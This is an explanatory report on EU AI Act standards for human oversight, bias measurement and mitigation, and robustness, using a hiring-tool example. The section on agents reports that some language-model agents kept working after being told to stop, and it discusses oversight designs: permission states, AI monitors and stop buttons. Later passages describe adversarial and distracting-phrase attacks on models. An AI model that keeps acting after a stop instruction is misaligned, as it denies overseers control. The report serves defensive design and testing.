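Workloads should be limited so that reviewers have time to check a tool's output. A recruiter with 900 applications and four hours has 16 seconds for each, which isn't enough to check anything. With 100 applications, she would have almost two and a half minutes for each, enough to make checking possible, though she may still simply agree with the tool.

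Training is more doubtful, since people in the experiments failed to learn from explanations. Practice with feedback may work better than a lecture on automation bias. AESIA (2025), a guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends training that ends with an evaluation, and a "forced error mode" in which the system deliberately produces wrong output to test its users. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Forced errors at least measure oversight, but the guide's recommendation does not prove that they improve it.

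Suppose the provider plants ten misread CVs among a recruiter's real applications, keeping them out of hiring decisions, and she catches six. If her checking reduces the risk in proportion, the likelihood of harm falls from 80% to 32%, close to the 30% in the register. But with only ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 26% to 88%. The remaining likelihood of harm could therefore be from about 10% to 59%, and the risk score from 2 to 12, which could exceed the provider's limit of 10. The provider would need many more planted errors, spread over several recruiters and ordinary working days, before it could rely on the lower score.

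The provider and the employer also have to divide this work, because the provider can build the forced error mode but the employer decides how many applications each recruiter gets. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias, and discuss how hard it would be to enforce a duty to enable awareness. An inspector would find it much easier to check a catch rate than a recruiter's state of mind. The draft prEN 18229-3 has a clause on testing for automation bias, which could give inspectors something to check.

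Walter proposes using human overseers only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the specific case. This seems too strict if it means removing a recruiter who catches 30% of errors without putting anything in her place. The provider could keep her but claim no reduction in risk until a test supports one. That would also remove the temptation to add a nominal overseer to make a register look better.

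### Agents that act faster than people

TS 8200 works well for a truck that is either moving or standing still. It is harder to apply to language-model agents, which use other software to carry out tasks such as reading job applications, emailing applicants and booking interviews. ISO/IEC recommend that each state last long enough for people to test it and act on it, and that qualified people be able to observe it. They also acknowledge that nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so unidentified states can always exist.

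Designers can define an agent's states by what it has permission to do, such as reading, drafting, sending or nothing at all, because its possible reasoning is too varied to list. An agent without access to the mail server cannot send a rejection, whatever its reasoning. But these states are coarse, and an agent in the drafting state could still write a discriminatory assessment.

Large numbers of fast-acting agents are also hard to oversee. If 200 agents each take one action every 5 seconds, they take 40 actions a second. A person who needs 10 seconds to approve an action could review only one in 400. If each agent has four permission states, the group has more than 10^120 possible combinations, too many to test. The designer therefore needs a few states that apply to the whole group, such as "no agent may send".

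People can then concentrate on actions that are hard to undo, such as sending rejection emails. The system could hold all of these emails for a day while a recruiter reads a sample. Applicants would wait a day longer, but the recruiter could easily cancel a rejection before it is sent.

A second AI system could monitor the other actions at machine speed, since TS 8200 allows a non-human controller. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents, it may miss the same errors. For high-risk uses, Article 14 would still require people who can oversee the whole arrangement. These people would have to test the monitor with planted errors as carefully as they test a recruiter.

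In experiments, some language-model agents have kept working after being told to stop. A stop button should therefore cut off the agents' access to other software and cancel any tasks they have delegated, rather than rely on them to obey a message.

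## Measuring and reducing unwanted bias

Testers look for bias by comparing groups, because a recruiter who checks applications one at a time cannot see whether a hiring tool marks down a whole group. Standards bodies call the problem "unwanted" bias because they define bias broadly. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) defines it as any systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups. A tool that ranks applicants for a welding job needs bias in this sense, because it would be useless if it treated welders and florists alike. The report also describes neutral bias, as when a self-driving car keeps mistaking mailboxes for fire hydrants but avoids both equally well.

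The report distinguishes bias from fairness, which it does not define because ideas of fairness vary so much between cultures and contexts. An employer who rejected every applicant would show no bias, but qualified applicants could still call the policy unfair.

It is not entirely clear who decides whether a bias is unwanted. The German standards institute, DIN, says on its project page, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), that the draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, includes bias unwanted "by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". An employer who specifies "no career gaps" wants the resulting difference in treatment, but a court might still find that it discriminates indirectly against women. The draft's scope also refers to the AI Act, which should limit this loophole because Article 10 requires providers to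 look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whatever the specification says.

### Where bias enters

TR 24027 groups the sources of bias into human thinking, data and engineering decisions. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) counts 23 types of bias defined in the report. Human assumptions often cause bias in the data and in engineering decisions. If past recruiters distrusted career gaps, the ranking tool learns what a good applicant looks like from decisions that reflect that distrust. ISO/IEC give a similar example from parole decisions, where arrest records are used to measure crime, so a group that the police arrest too often appears more likely to reoffend.

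Engineers can add bias to sound data. In another of ISO/IEC's examples, a developer sorts people into short, average and tall, with cut-offs that put most of one gender in the lower two categories. Removing gender from the data doesn't reliably prevent bias, because titles, occupations and shopping habits can reveal it.

The way people use a model can make a small bias much larger. Suppose a model scores job applicants from two groups, and the groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If recruiters set a cut-off that admits the top half of the higher-scoring group to interview, members of the other group are 84% as likely to get one. If recruiters use the same model but raise the cut-off to admit only about the top 2% of the higher-scoring group, members of the other group are 61% as likely.

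### Representative data

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. In the ISO/IEC 5259 series, part 2 provides data quality measures and part 4 provides a process for applying them. The draft European standard prEN 18284 defines metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce.

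ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (October 2024), connects data quality to bias. The final draft, from June 2024, requires representative test data. It also requires representative training data, unless the algorithm is designed to work without representative data. The organisation must also measure data quality for each at-risk group, including whether one group's records have more gaps than another's.

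A representative sample can still include too few members of a minority to test how well a tool works for them. If a minority makes up 3% of applicants, a representative test set of 2,000 CVs contains 60 of its members. If 30% of them are qualified, testers would have only 18 people from whom to estimate how often the tool finds qualified members of the group. An estimate of 80% would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. Testers should therefore include extra CVs from small groups and correct for the added CVs when they calculate overall figures.

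Representative data can also reproduce past discrimination. An archive of every job application from the last ten years represents those applications perfectly, but it also reflects the recruiters' prejudices. The JRC therefore expects European data standards to start from the risks the provider has identified and to require evidence that the chosen quality metrics suit those risks.

### Four ways to compare groups

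In the formulas below, *Y* = 1 means that an applicant is qualified, *Ŷ* = 1 means that the tool selects her, and *G* is her group, either *a* or *b*. P(… | …) is the probability of the first thing given the second.

- **Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = *b*).
- **Equal opportunity** requires the tool to find the same share of qualified people in each group: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *b*).
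- **Equalised odds** adds that it must wrongly select the same share of unqualified people: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = *b*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.
- **Predictive parity** requires selected people to be equally likely to be qualified: P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = *b*).

TR 24027 has sections on the first three but not on predictive parity. Its section on "predictive equality", despite the similar name, is about the share of unqualified people who are selected.

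Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and 30% of group A and 60% of group B are qualified. In both groups, the tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 600 |
| Qualified and selected | 240 (80%) | 480 (80%) |
| Unqualified and selected | 70 of 700 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All selected | 310 (31%) | 520 (52%) |
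| Share of the selected who are qualified | 77% | 92% |

The tool satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly, but fails demographic parity and predictive parity by a wide margin. Group A's selection rate is 60% of group B's, and under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is evidence of adverse impact. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools also uses a similar ratio.

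The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of metric. A tool might select 30% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 30% of Black women. If the four groups are the same size, it selects 40% of men, women, white people and Black people, so separate tests for gender and race would show no disparity. ISO/IEC recognise this problem and mention testing combinations of characteristics, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group.

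### Why no tool can pass every test

The conflict in the table is mathematical. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that in any group, 70% of the people who score 70% turn out to be qualified. The average score of qualified people should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of unqualified people. They proved that no scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of qualified people.

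Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Write *p* for the share of a group that is qualified, PPV for the share of the selected who are qualified, TPR for the share of qualified people selected and FPR for the share of unqualified people selected. Then:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If the proportion of qualified people differs between groups, a tool with the same positive predictive value (PPV) for each group can't also have the same true positive rate and false positive rate for each, apart from trivial cases such as a perfect tool. To raise group A's PPV to group B's 92% while still finding 80% of qualified people, the tool would have to cut group A's false positive rate from 10% to 2.9%. Unqualified people in group B would then be 3.5 times as likely to be selected as those in group A.

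Demographic parity would also cause errors in this example. If the tool selected 520 people from group A, at least 220 of them would be unqualified, because the group has only 300 qualified members. If it selected 310 from group B instead, it would reject at least 290 qualified people.

The results matter less when the groups have similar shares of qualified people. If 50% of one group and 55% of the other were qualified, with the same error rates, the tool would select 45% and 48.5% of the two groups, and 89% and 91% of those selected would be qualified. The tool would pass on all four metrics if the standard allowed a difference of five percentage points. TR 24027 calls this allowance the "delta" and suggests setting it before testing.

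A standard therefore cannot sensibly require every metric to pass regardless of the groups, but if it lets the provider choose freely, the provider can pick whichever metric its product already satisfies. The final draft of TS 12791 leaves the choice of metrics and limits to the organisation, but requires it to set and justify its acceptance criteria before the evaluation, document why it chose its metrics, and explain any difference in performance between groups to the relevant stakeholders. IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias, is also mainly about process. It requires developers to keep a "bias profile" that records their decisions about bias throughout the life cycle.

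The European draft may be more specific. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines a June 2025 version with clauses on managing, assessing and reducing bias. Davenport, who leads the working group, marked the part on measures "help welcomed". The German edition of the draft is dated November 2026.

A useful minimum would be for providers to publish all four figures, the qualified share in each group, and the uncertainty. Testing 300 people from each group in the example would give 90 qualified people in A and 180 in B, so the difference in TPR would be uncertain by about ten points either way. A provider could not use that test to show that the difference is within a five-point delta.

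Three of the four metrics also depend on knowing who is qualified. Suppose 400 members of group A are qualified, but past recruiters labelled only 300 of them as qualified. The tool selects 240 of those 300 and 10% of everyone else, including 10 of the 100 mislabelled people. It therefore selects 250 of the 400 qualified people, or 62.5%, but the true positive rate calculated from the labels is 80%. The selection rate is safer where labels come from doubtful past decisions, because it doesn't rely on them. Where experts have assessed every applicant on job-related skills, equal opportunity is a better main metric for hiring, since it protects qualified people whom the tool might miss.

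### What treatments cost

Developers can treat bias before, during or after training. Before training, they can change the data or give some records more weight. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) weights each record by how common its combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. If 600 of the 1,000 men and 300 of the 1,000 women in an archive were hired, each hired woman gets a weight of 1.5 and each hired man 0.75. The weighted hiring rate is then 45% for both groups. A model trained this way will probably match the old decisions less closely, which counts as lost accuracy even where those decisions were wrong.

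Deleting information is easier but less dependable. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict occupations from almost 400,000 online biographies. The models' accuracy still differed by gender after the researchers removed names and pronouns.

During training, developers can penalise a model for treating groups differently. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a model to predict high incomes from census data while a second model tried to work out each person's sex from the predictions. The first model was rewarded for defeating the second. Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, but the error rates show who paid for the improvement:

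| | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning women missed | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| High-earning men missed | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Other women wrongly predicted to earn a lot | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Other men wrongly predicted to earn a lot | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed shrank from about eight percentage points to one, almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. It barely improved for high-earning women. Under a standard that measured only the gap, this would count as a success, so providers should report each group's error rates before and after bias treatment.

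After training, developers can set a different cut-off for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro calculated what this would cost a lender, using American credit scores, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. The lender wouldn't need to retrain its model, but it would need to know each applicant's race.

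Separate cut-offs are legally risky in hiring. US law forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests. The EU's Court of Justice has rejected automatic preference for women, though it accepts some preferences that leave room for individual assessment. TR 24027 still gives a hiring system that favours an under-represented gender as an example of bias with a positive effect. A provider should get legal advice before building such a system.

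Treatments for bias often fail to improve fairness. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 methods on eight decision tasks. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced predictive performance in 53%. In 25% of cases, both fairness and performance got worse. The final draft of TS 12791 lists many treatments and warns that they can fail or increase the risk of bias, so a provider has to measure bias again after applying one.

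### Testing needs sensitive data

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, testers need to know people's ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as a special category of personal data, along with health, religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership, and prohibits its use unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't special categories, so the provider of the ranking tool can compare men and women under the ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to do the same for ethnicity or disability.

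The final draft of TS 12791 requires group labels for checking training data where the groups can be identified from the available data. In its example, a credit-rating system does not use gender as an input, but its testers keep gender as separate metadata. This requirement is sensible because developers cannot measure differences between groups without identifying them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the exception for bias testing from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

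- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
- The provider doesn't give other parties the data or access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
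- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The amendment extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other systems and models, but does not require them to test. National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January that such processing be strictly necessary, clearly limited and well safeguarded. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" requirement and applies all six conditions to the newly covered providers and deployers.

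The ban on sharing complicates bias testing in hiring. An employer may hold data on applicants' ethnicity but cannot simply send the records to the provider, which has the model and the engineers. An outside auditor may also have trouble getting access. It would be better for the employer to run the provider's test on its own computers and return only totals for each group, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify individuals.

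Whether synthetic data would be effective depends on the question. A tester can find out if the tool reacts to names by submitting invented CVs that differ only in the name, without data on any real person's ethnicity. But invented CVs can't show how often the tool misses real qualified applicants from a minority, because the tester would have to make up how their careers differ from those of other applicants. Standards could help providers decide when synthetic data is enough, but Davenport reported in 2025 that the committee was not standardising the exception, because it was a permission rather than a requirement and the committee lacked the knowledge to define phrases such as "strictly necessary".

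### Bias in language models

TS 12791 covers classification and regression, but its final draft also suggests tests for generative AI. One is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2022). A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which one did something discreditable. In some versions the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks the stereotyped person instead of "can't be determined" shows bias. Another, Winogender, tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. The draft also recommends counterfactual prompting, in which testers change only the group mentioned in a prompt and compare the answers.

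Good scores on short bias tests predict little about a model's bias in realistic tasks. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared standard measures of gender and occupation bias with the same measures applied to bedtime stories, user personas and language-learning exercises, and found no significant correlation. The model that was least biased on the standard tests was also the least biased in the realistic tasks no more often than chance.

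Models that avoid openly prejudiced answers can still make stereotyped associations. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found such associations in eight models trained to reject explicit prejudice. The associations also appeared in the models' decisions, such as whom to recommend for a job.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on CV screening. Instructing the models to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt also described the company and told them to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white and female over male candidates. The models could infer race from details such as the applicant's college, and their written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Editing the parts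 of the models' internal activity that represented race and gender reduced the difference to below 2.5%.

The direction of the bias varies across studies. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had models score about 361,000 randomised CVs. Women scored higher than men with similar backgrounds, but Black men scored lower. Because a provider can't rely on another study's result, it should test its own model with its own instructions, job descriptions and cut-offs before correcting for any bias, and repeat the test when any of these change.

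International standards work on language models is at an early stage. ETUC reported in February 2026 that ISO/IEC had approved project 26200 to define test methods and bias mitigation strategies for language models. The standard should not allow a benchmark score as sufficient evidence for a hiring system.

### Whether a metric can express discrimination law

In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) doubt that standards bodies can settle what counts as bias. The concept is contested and depends on context, and they argue that the AI Act hands difficult questions of value to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. The resulting standard could be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. They also point out that the two relevant documents JTC 21 had approved by then, a report on data governance and the European edition of TS 12791, do not address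 the dispute over what bias is.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) makes a related argument from EU case law. Courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disparity has to be and whether the employer had a good reason for it. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy. It said the difference did not appear considerable on its face, but that a smaller disparity could count if it persisted for a long time, which a fixed delta would not capture.

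Courts do use statistics, however. Wachter and colleagues themselves propose a standard statistical measure as evidence for judges, which compares the make-up of the selected and rejected groups after taking account of relevant factors. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination can be easier to detect in algorithms than in human decisions, provided the law requires good records. An investigator can rerun a model with one detail changed to see whether the result changes, but can't repeat a recruiter's past decision in the same way.

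The sceptics are right that passing a metric does not establish that a system is lawful, but that isn't a reason to leave metrics out of standards. Without them, an applicant who suspects discrimination has very little evidence to show a court. In the job-application example, selection rates of 31% and 52% could support a claim of indirect discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the criteria that produced those rates, and equal error rates would help the employer only if "qualified" meant having skills the job needs. Full compliance with a cited version of prEN 18283 would give a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act's requirements, not with the equality laws under which the applicant would sue.

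## Robustness to changed and adverse inputs

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under changed or adverse conditions. A hiring tool can be accurate and fair on its test data but fail on next month's applications because they differ from the data it was trained and tested on. No laboratory can test every possible condition, so a useful robustness claim has to state which conditions it covers.

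### What a robustness claim has to name

"The tool is robust" is neither true nor false until somebody names the conditions, the measure of performance and the largest acceptable drop. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call the performance "robustness of what" and the conditions "robustness to what". If *P*₀ is performance under normal conditions, *P*c is performance under condition *c*, and *d* is the tolerated drop, the claim is:

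*P*₀ − *P*c ≤ *d*, for every condition *c* in the stated set

For the job-application ranking tool, *P* could be the share of CVs whose employment dates the software reads correctly. The conditions could be six common layouts, with a tolerated drop of five percentage points. Suppose the share is 98% for the standard layout and four others, but 74% for the sixth. The average is 94%, only four points below the standard layout, so a claim about the average would pass. The claim above fails because applicants who use the sixth layout face a drop of 24 points.

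A tool can also perform poorly even if its drop is small. A tool that falls from 60% to 59% meets the five-point limit, while one that falls from 98% to 92% does not, although the second performs far better under both conditions. Providers should therefore publish performance under adverse conditions as well as the drop.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. In the first, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both groups compared the same measure of accuracy before and after the change, but neither result shows whether the system would pass the other test.

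### Noise, shift and attack

Natural variation occurs within a system's intended use, such as when an applicant makes a typing error or scans a certificate at a slight angle. Distribution shift means that the inputs as a whole differ from the training data, for example because an employer that used to hire warehouse staff starts hiring nurses. An adversarial input is designed to cause an error.

Performance can fall under distribution shift even if the system processes each input as before. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 86% of men's words right and 96% of women's. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 91%. If 80% of the speakers are men, it falls to 88%.

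That example adapts one from the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025), part of a series on the robustness of neural networks. The draft separates in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual inputs within the intended use, from out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns inputs that fall outside that use or are distributed differently. The distinction isn't entirely consistent, since the draft also discusses distribution shift under the in-domain heading. Providers should describe the conditions they tested instead of relying on either label.

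### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1 of the series, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), sorts tests into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data, such as 2,000 CVs in unusual layouts. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement, so another laboratory may not be able to reproduce the results. According to ISO/IEC, each group gives only partial indicators, and an evaluator usually needs to combine them.

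In the report's workflow, the evaluator states a goal, plans and conducts tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has met the goal. If it hasn't, the evaluator returns to an earlier step and may modify the metrics. Changing a metric is reasonable when it was badly chosen, but this would also let a provider keep changing the metric until the system passed.

Part 2, an International Standard on formal methods, requires the domain, or set of possible inputs, to have clearly defined attributes, such as a maximum sentence length or a minimum image size (ISO/IEC, 2023). A criterion for stability, the extent to which outputs stay the same when inputs change, must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. Comparisons of two networks on such a criterion must use the same task, domain and objective.

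Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, which ISO lists as under development. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. The draft requires the evaluator to set thresholds before the assessment, which closes the loophole in part 1's workflow.

Parts 2 and 3 follow the stages of the system's life cycle. The entries for part 2 come from the contents list of the ISO/IEC standard, which has no separate clauses for some stages.

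| Stage | Part 2, formal methods | Part 3 draft, statistical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | No separate clause | Specify the robustness objectives, metrics and perturbations (changes to the input) |
| Design and development | Identify the features the network recognises; check separability | Describe the data; set any missing thresholds |
| Verification and validation | Cover parts of the input domain; measure the impact of perturbations | Test each perturbation separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations |
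| Deployment | A clause on robustness during deployment | Check whether new hardware or arithmetic breaches the thresholds |
| Operation and monitoring | Check robustness on the domain of operation; look for changes | Regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds |
| Continuous validation | No separate clause | If the network keeps learning, test it on both old and new data |
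| Re-evaluation | No separate clause | Repeat the earlier assessments; document how the network and its domain have changed |
| Retirement | No separate clause | Make a final assessment, which can help designers of the replacement |

Part 1 doesn't tie its empirical methods to particular stages, but a field trial fits best between validation and full deployment. For example, the ranking tool could score real applications for a month while recruiters work without seeing the scores.

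Under the part 3 draft, a system "shall be considered robust" for the tested property if the measured drop is below the threshold. Like ETSI's leak limit, this rule makes no allowance for uncertainty. If the ranking tool reads 98% of 500 ordinary CVs correctly and 96.4% of 500 unusual ones, the drop of 1.6 points passes a two-point limit, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a slight improvement to a drop of about 3.6 points.

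### A proof with two inputs

A formal proof can remove that uncertainty for a precisely defined set of inputs. Suppose a tiny model invites an applicant to interview if this score is above zero:

score = 2*a* − *b* + 0.5

Here *a* is the applicant's result on a skills test and *b* is her commuting distance, both scaled so that the average is 1. An average applicant scores 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so she gets an interview.

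Now let each input change by at most *e*. The score falls fastest when *a* drops to 1 − *e* and *b* rises to 1 + *e*:

lowest score = 2(1 − *e*) − (1 + *e*) + 0.5 = 1.5 − 3*e*

This stays above zero as long as *e* is below 0.5, so no combination of changes smaller than 0.5 can alter the decision. The proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. If *e* is 0.6, then *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 1.6 is a counterexample, with a score of −0.3.

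The guarantee is local because it applies only to applicants near *a* = *b* = 1. An applicant with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 scores 0.5, and her invitation is safe only against changes smaller than one sixth. A global guarantee would cover every possible applicant, but no model that both invites and rejects people could guarantee this property globally, since some possible applicants are always close to the cut-off. ISO/IEC note that local properties are easier to specify and more common in practice.

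Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because most random changes cancel in the sum. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a score adds or subtracts each of them, an attacker who changes each number by *e* and chooses the direction of every change can move the score by 3,072*e*. With random directions, the typical movement is only about 55*e*, since 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072. A classifier could therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail against a much smaller deliberate change.

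### Why deep networks are harder

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units, and cheap proof methods lose precision at each layer. The score above can be rewritten with a middle layer:

*u* = *a* + *b*, *v* = *a* − 2*b* + 4, score = *u* + *v* − 3.5

This is the same function, so the true limit is still 0.5. A simple method called interval bound propagation finds each unit's lowest value separately. These values are 2 − 2*e* for *u* and 3 − 3*e* for *v*, which give a lowest score of 1.5 − 5*e*. The method can therefore prove safety only when *e* is below 0.3. It is too pessimistic because it combines two lowest values that can't occur together, since *u* is lowest when *b* is small and *v* is lowest when *b* is large.

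ISO/IEC list three possible results of a formal method: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. In this example, interval bounds give a proof at *e* = 0.2 but are inconclusive at 0.4, although the decision is safe there too. If every layer of a network loosened the bounds by the same factor as in this example, ten layers would shrink the provable limit by a factor of about 165.

Exact methods avoid this loss but can take far too long. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a perturbation could make a unit's input either positive or negative, an exact method has to consider both cases, and 30 such units have more than a billion combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Modern tools start with bounds that are quick to compute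 and split only the cases that remain undecided.

An annual competition tests these tools on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in the 2025 round, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). One of the largest networks the competition has used, an image classifier introduced in 2022, has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but some of the problems set for it allow only one pixel to change. The small transformers in a 2023 benchmark had fewer than 80,000 parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, a transformer language model from 2024, has 671 billion.

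Readers can learn little about what a tool has proved from the number of parameters alone. A provider that advertises a "formally verified" network should also state the property checked, the range of inputs and the share of cases in which the tool reached a proof.

### How robust image classifiers are

Researchers have studied robustness to small changes in images more than any other form. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, contains small images in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. An attacker may typically change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the testers tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a method guarantees the correct answer under every permitted change.

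| Work | Images and permitted change | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 94% | 74%, empirical |
| De Palma and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 53% | 35%, certified |
| De Palma and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10, 2 steps per value | 80% | 63%, certified |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | ImageNet, total change of 0.5 | 83% | 71%, certified with high probability |

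*MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) raised the empirical record on CIFAR-10 to 75%. It also reached 62% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with changes of up to 4 steps. Ordinary classifiers reach about 99% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so the problem is far from solved even for small images.

The ImageNet certificate in the table is weaker than it looks. Its limit applies to the total change to an image, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A total change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's roughly 150,000 values alters each one by about a third of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

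A model's true robustness lies between the certified and the empirical result, because a better attack may find errors that earlier ones missed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 published defences they examined, although the developers had usually tried to test their defences against attacks tailored to them. A test report should therefore name the attacks used and the effort spent, and a laboratory should repeat the test when stronger attacks appear.

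Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 would level off at around 90%, and estimated that people would do no better, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. A standard that required 100% would penalise a model for correctly giving such an image a different label.

### Language models and rewording

Text can't be changed by a set amount such as 8 steps, so testers reword it or add irrelevant material. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions in six benchmarks and gave them to 34 language models. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A buyer could still have used the original scores to choose between models, but not to predict how often the chosen model would be right.

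In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant remark about how much cats sleep more than doubled the chance that a model would get a maths problem wrong. They had searched for phrases with this effect, so the result applies more to deliberate attacks than to irrelevant text that users happen to include.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tests more natural changes by adding typing errors, extra spaces, and hesitant or dramatic language to patients' messages without altering the medical facts. These changes made four models about 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. People who write hesitantly or make typing errors would therefore run a higher risk of not getting care they might need.

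Some reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid answer matching often marked correct answers wrong because of their phrasing. When another language model judged the answers by meaning instead, performance varied much less between prompts. A tester should rule out scoring as the cause before calling a model fragile.

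The provider of the ranking tool could reword 300 CVs, have people confirm that the facts are unchanged, and measure the share of applicants who cross the interview cut-off. It should then subtract the share who cross when it reruns the original CVs. If 4% cross on a rerun and 11% after rewording, about seven of the 11 percentage points are due to the wording.

### Small changes and real failures

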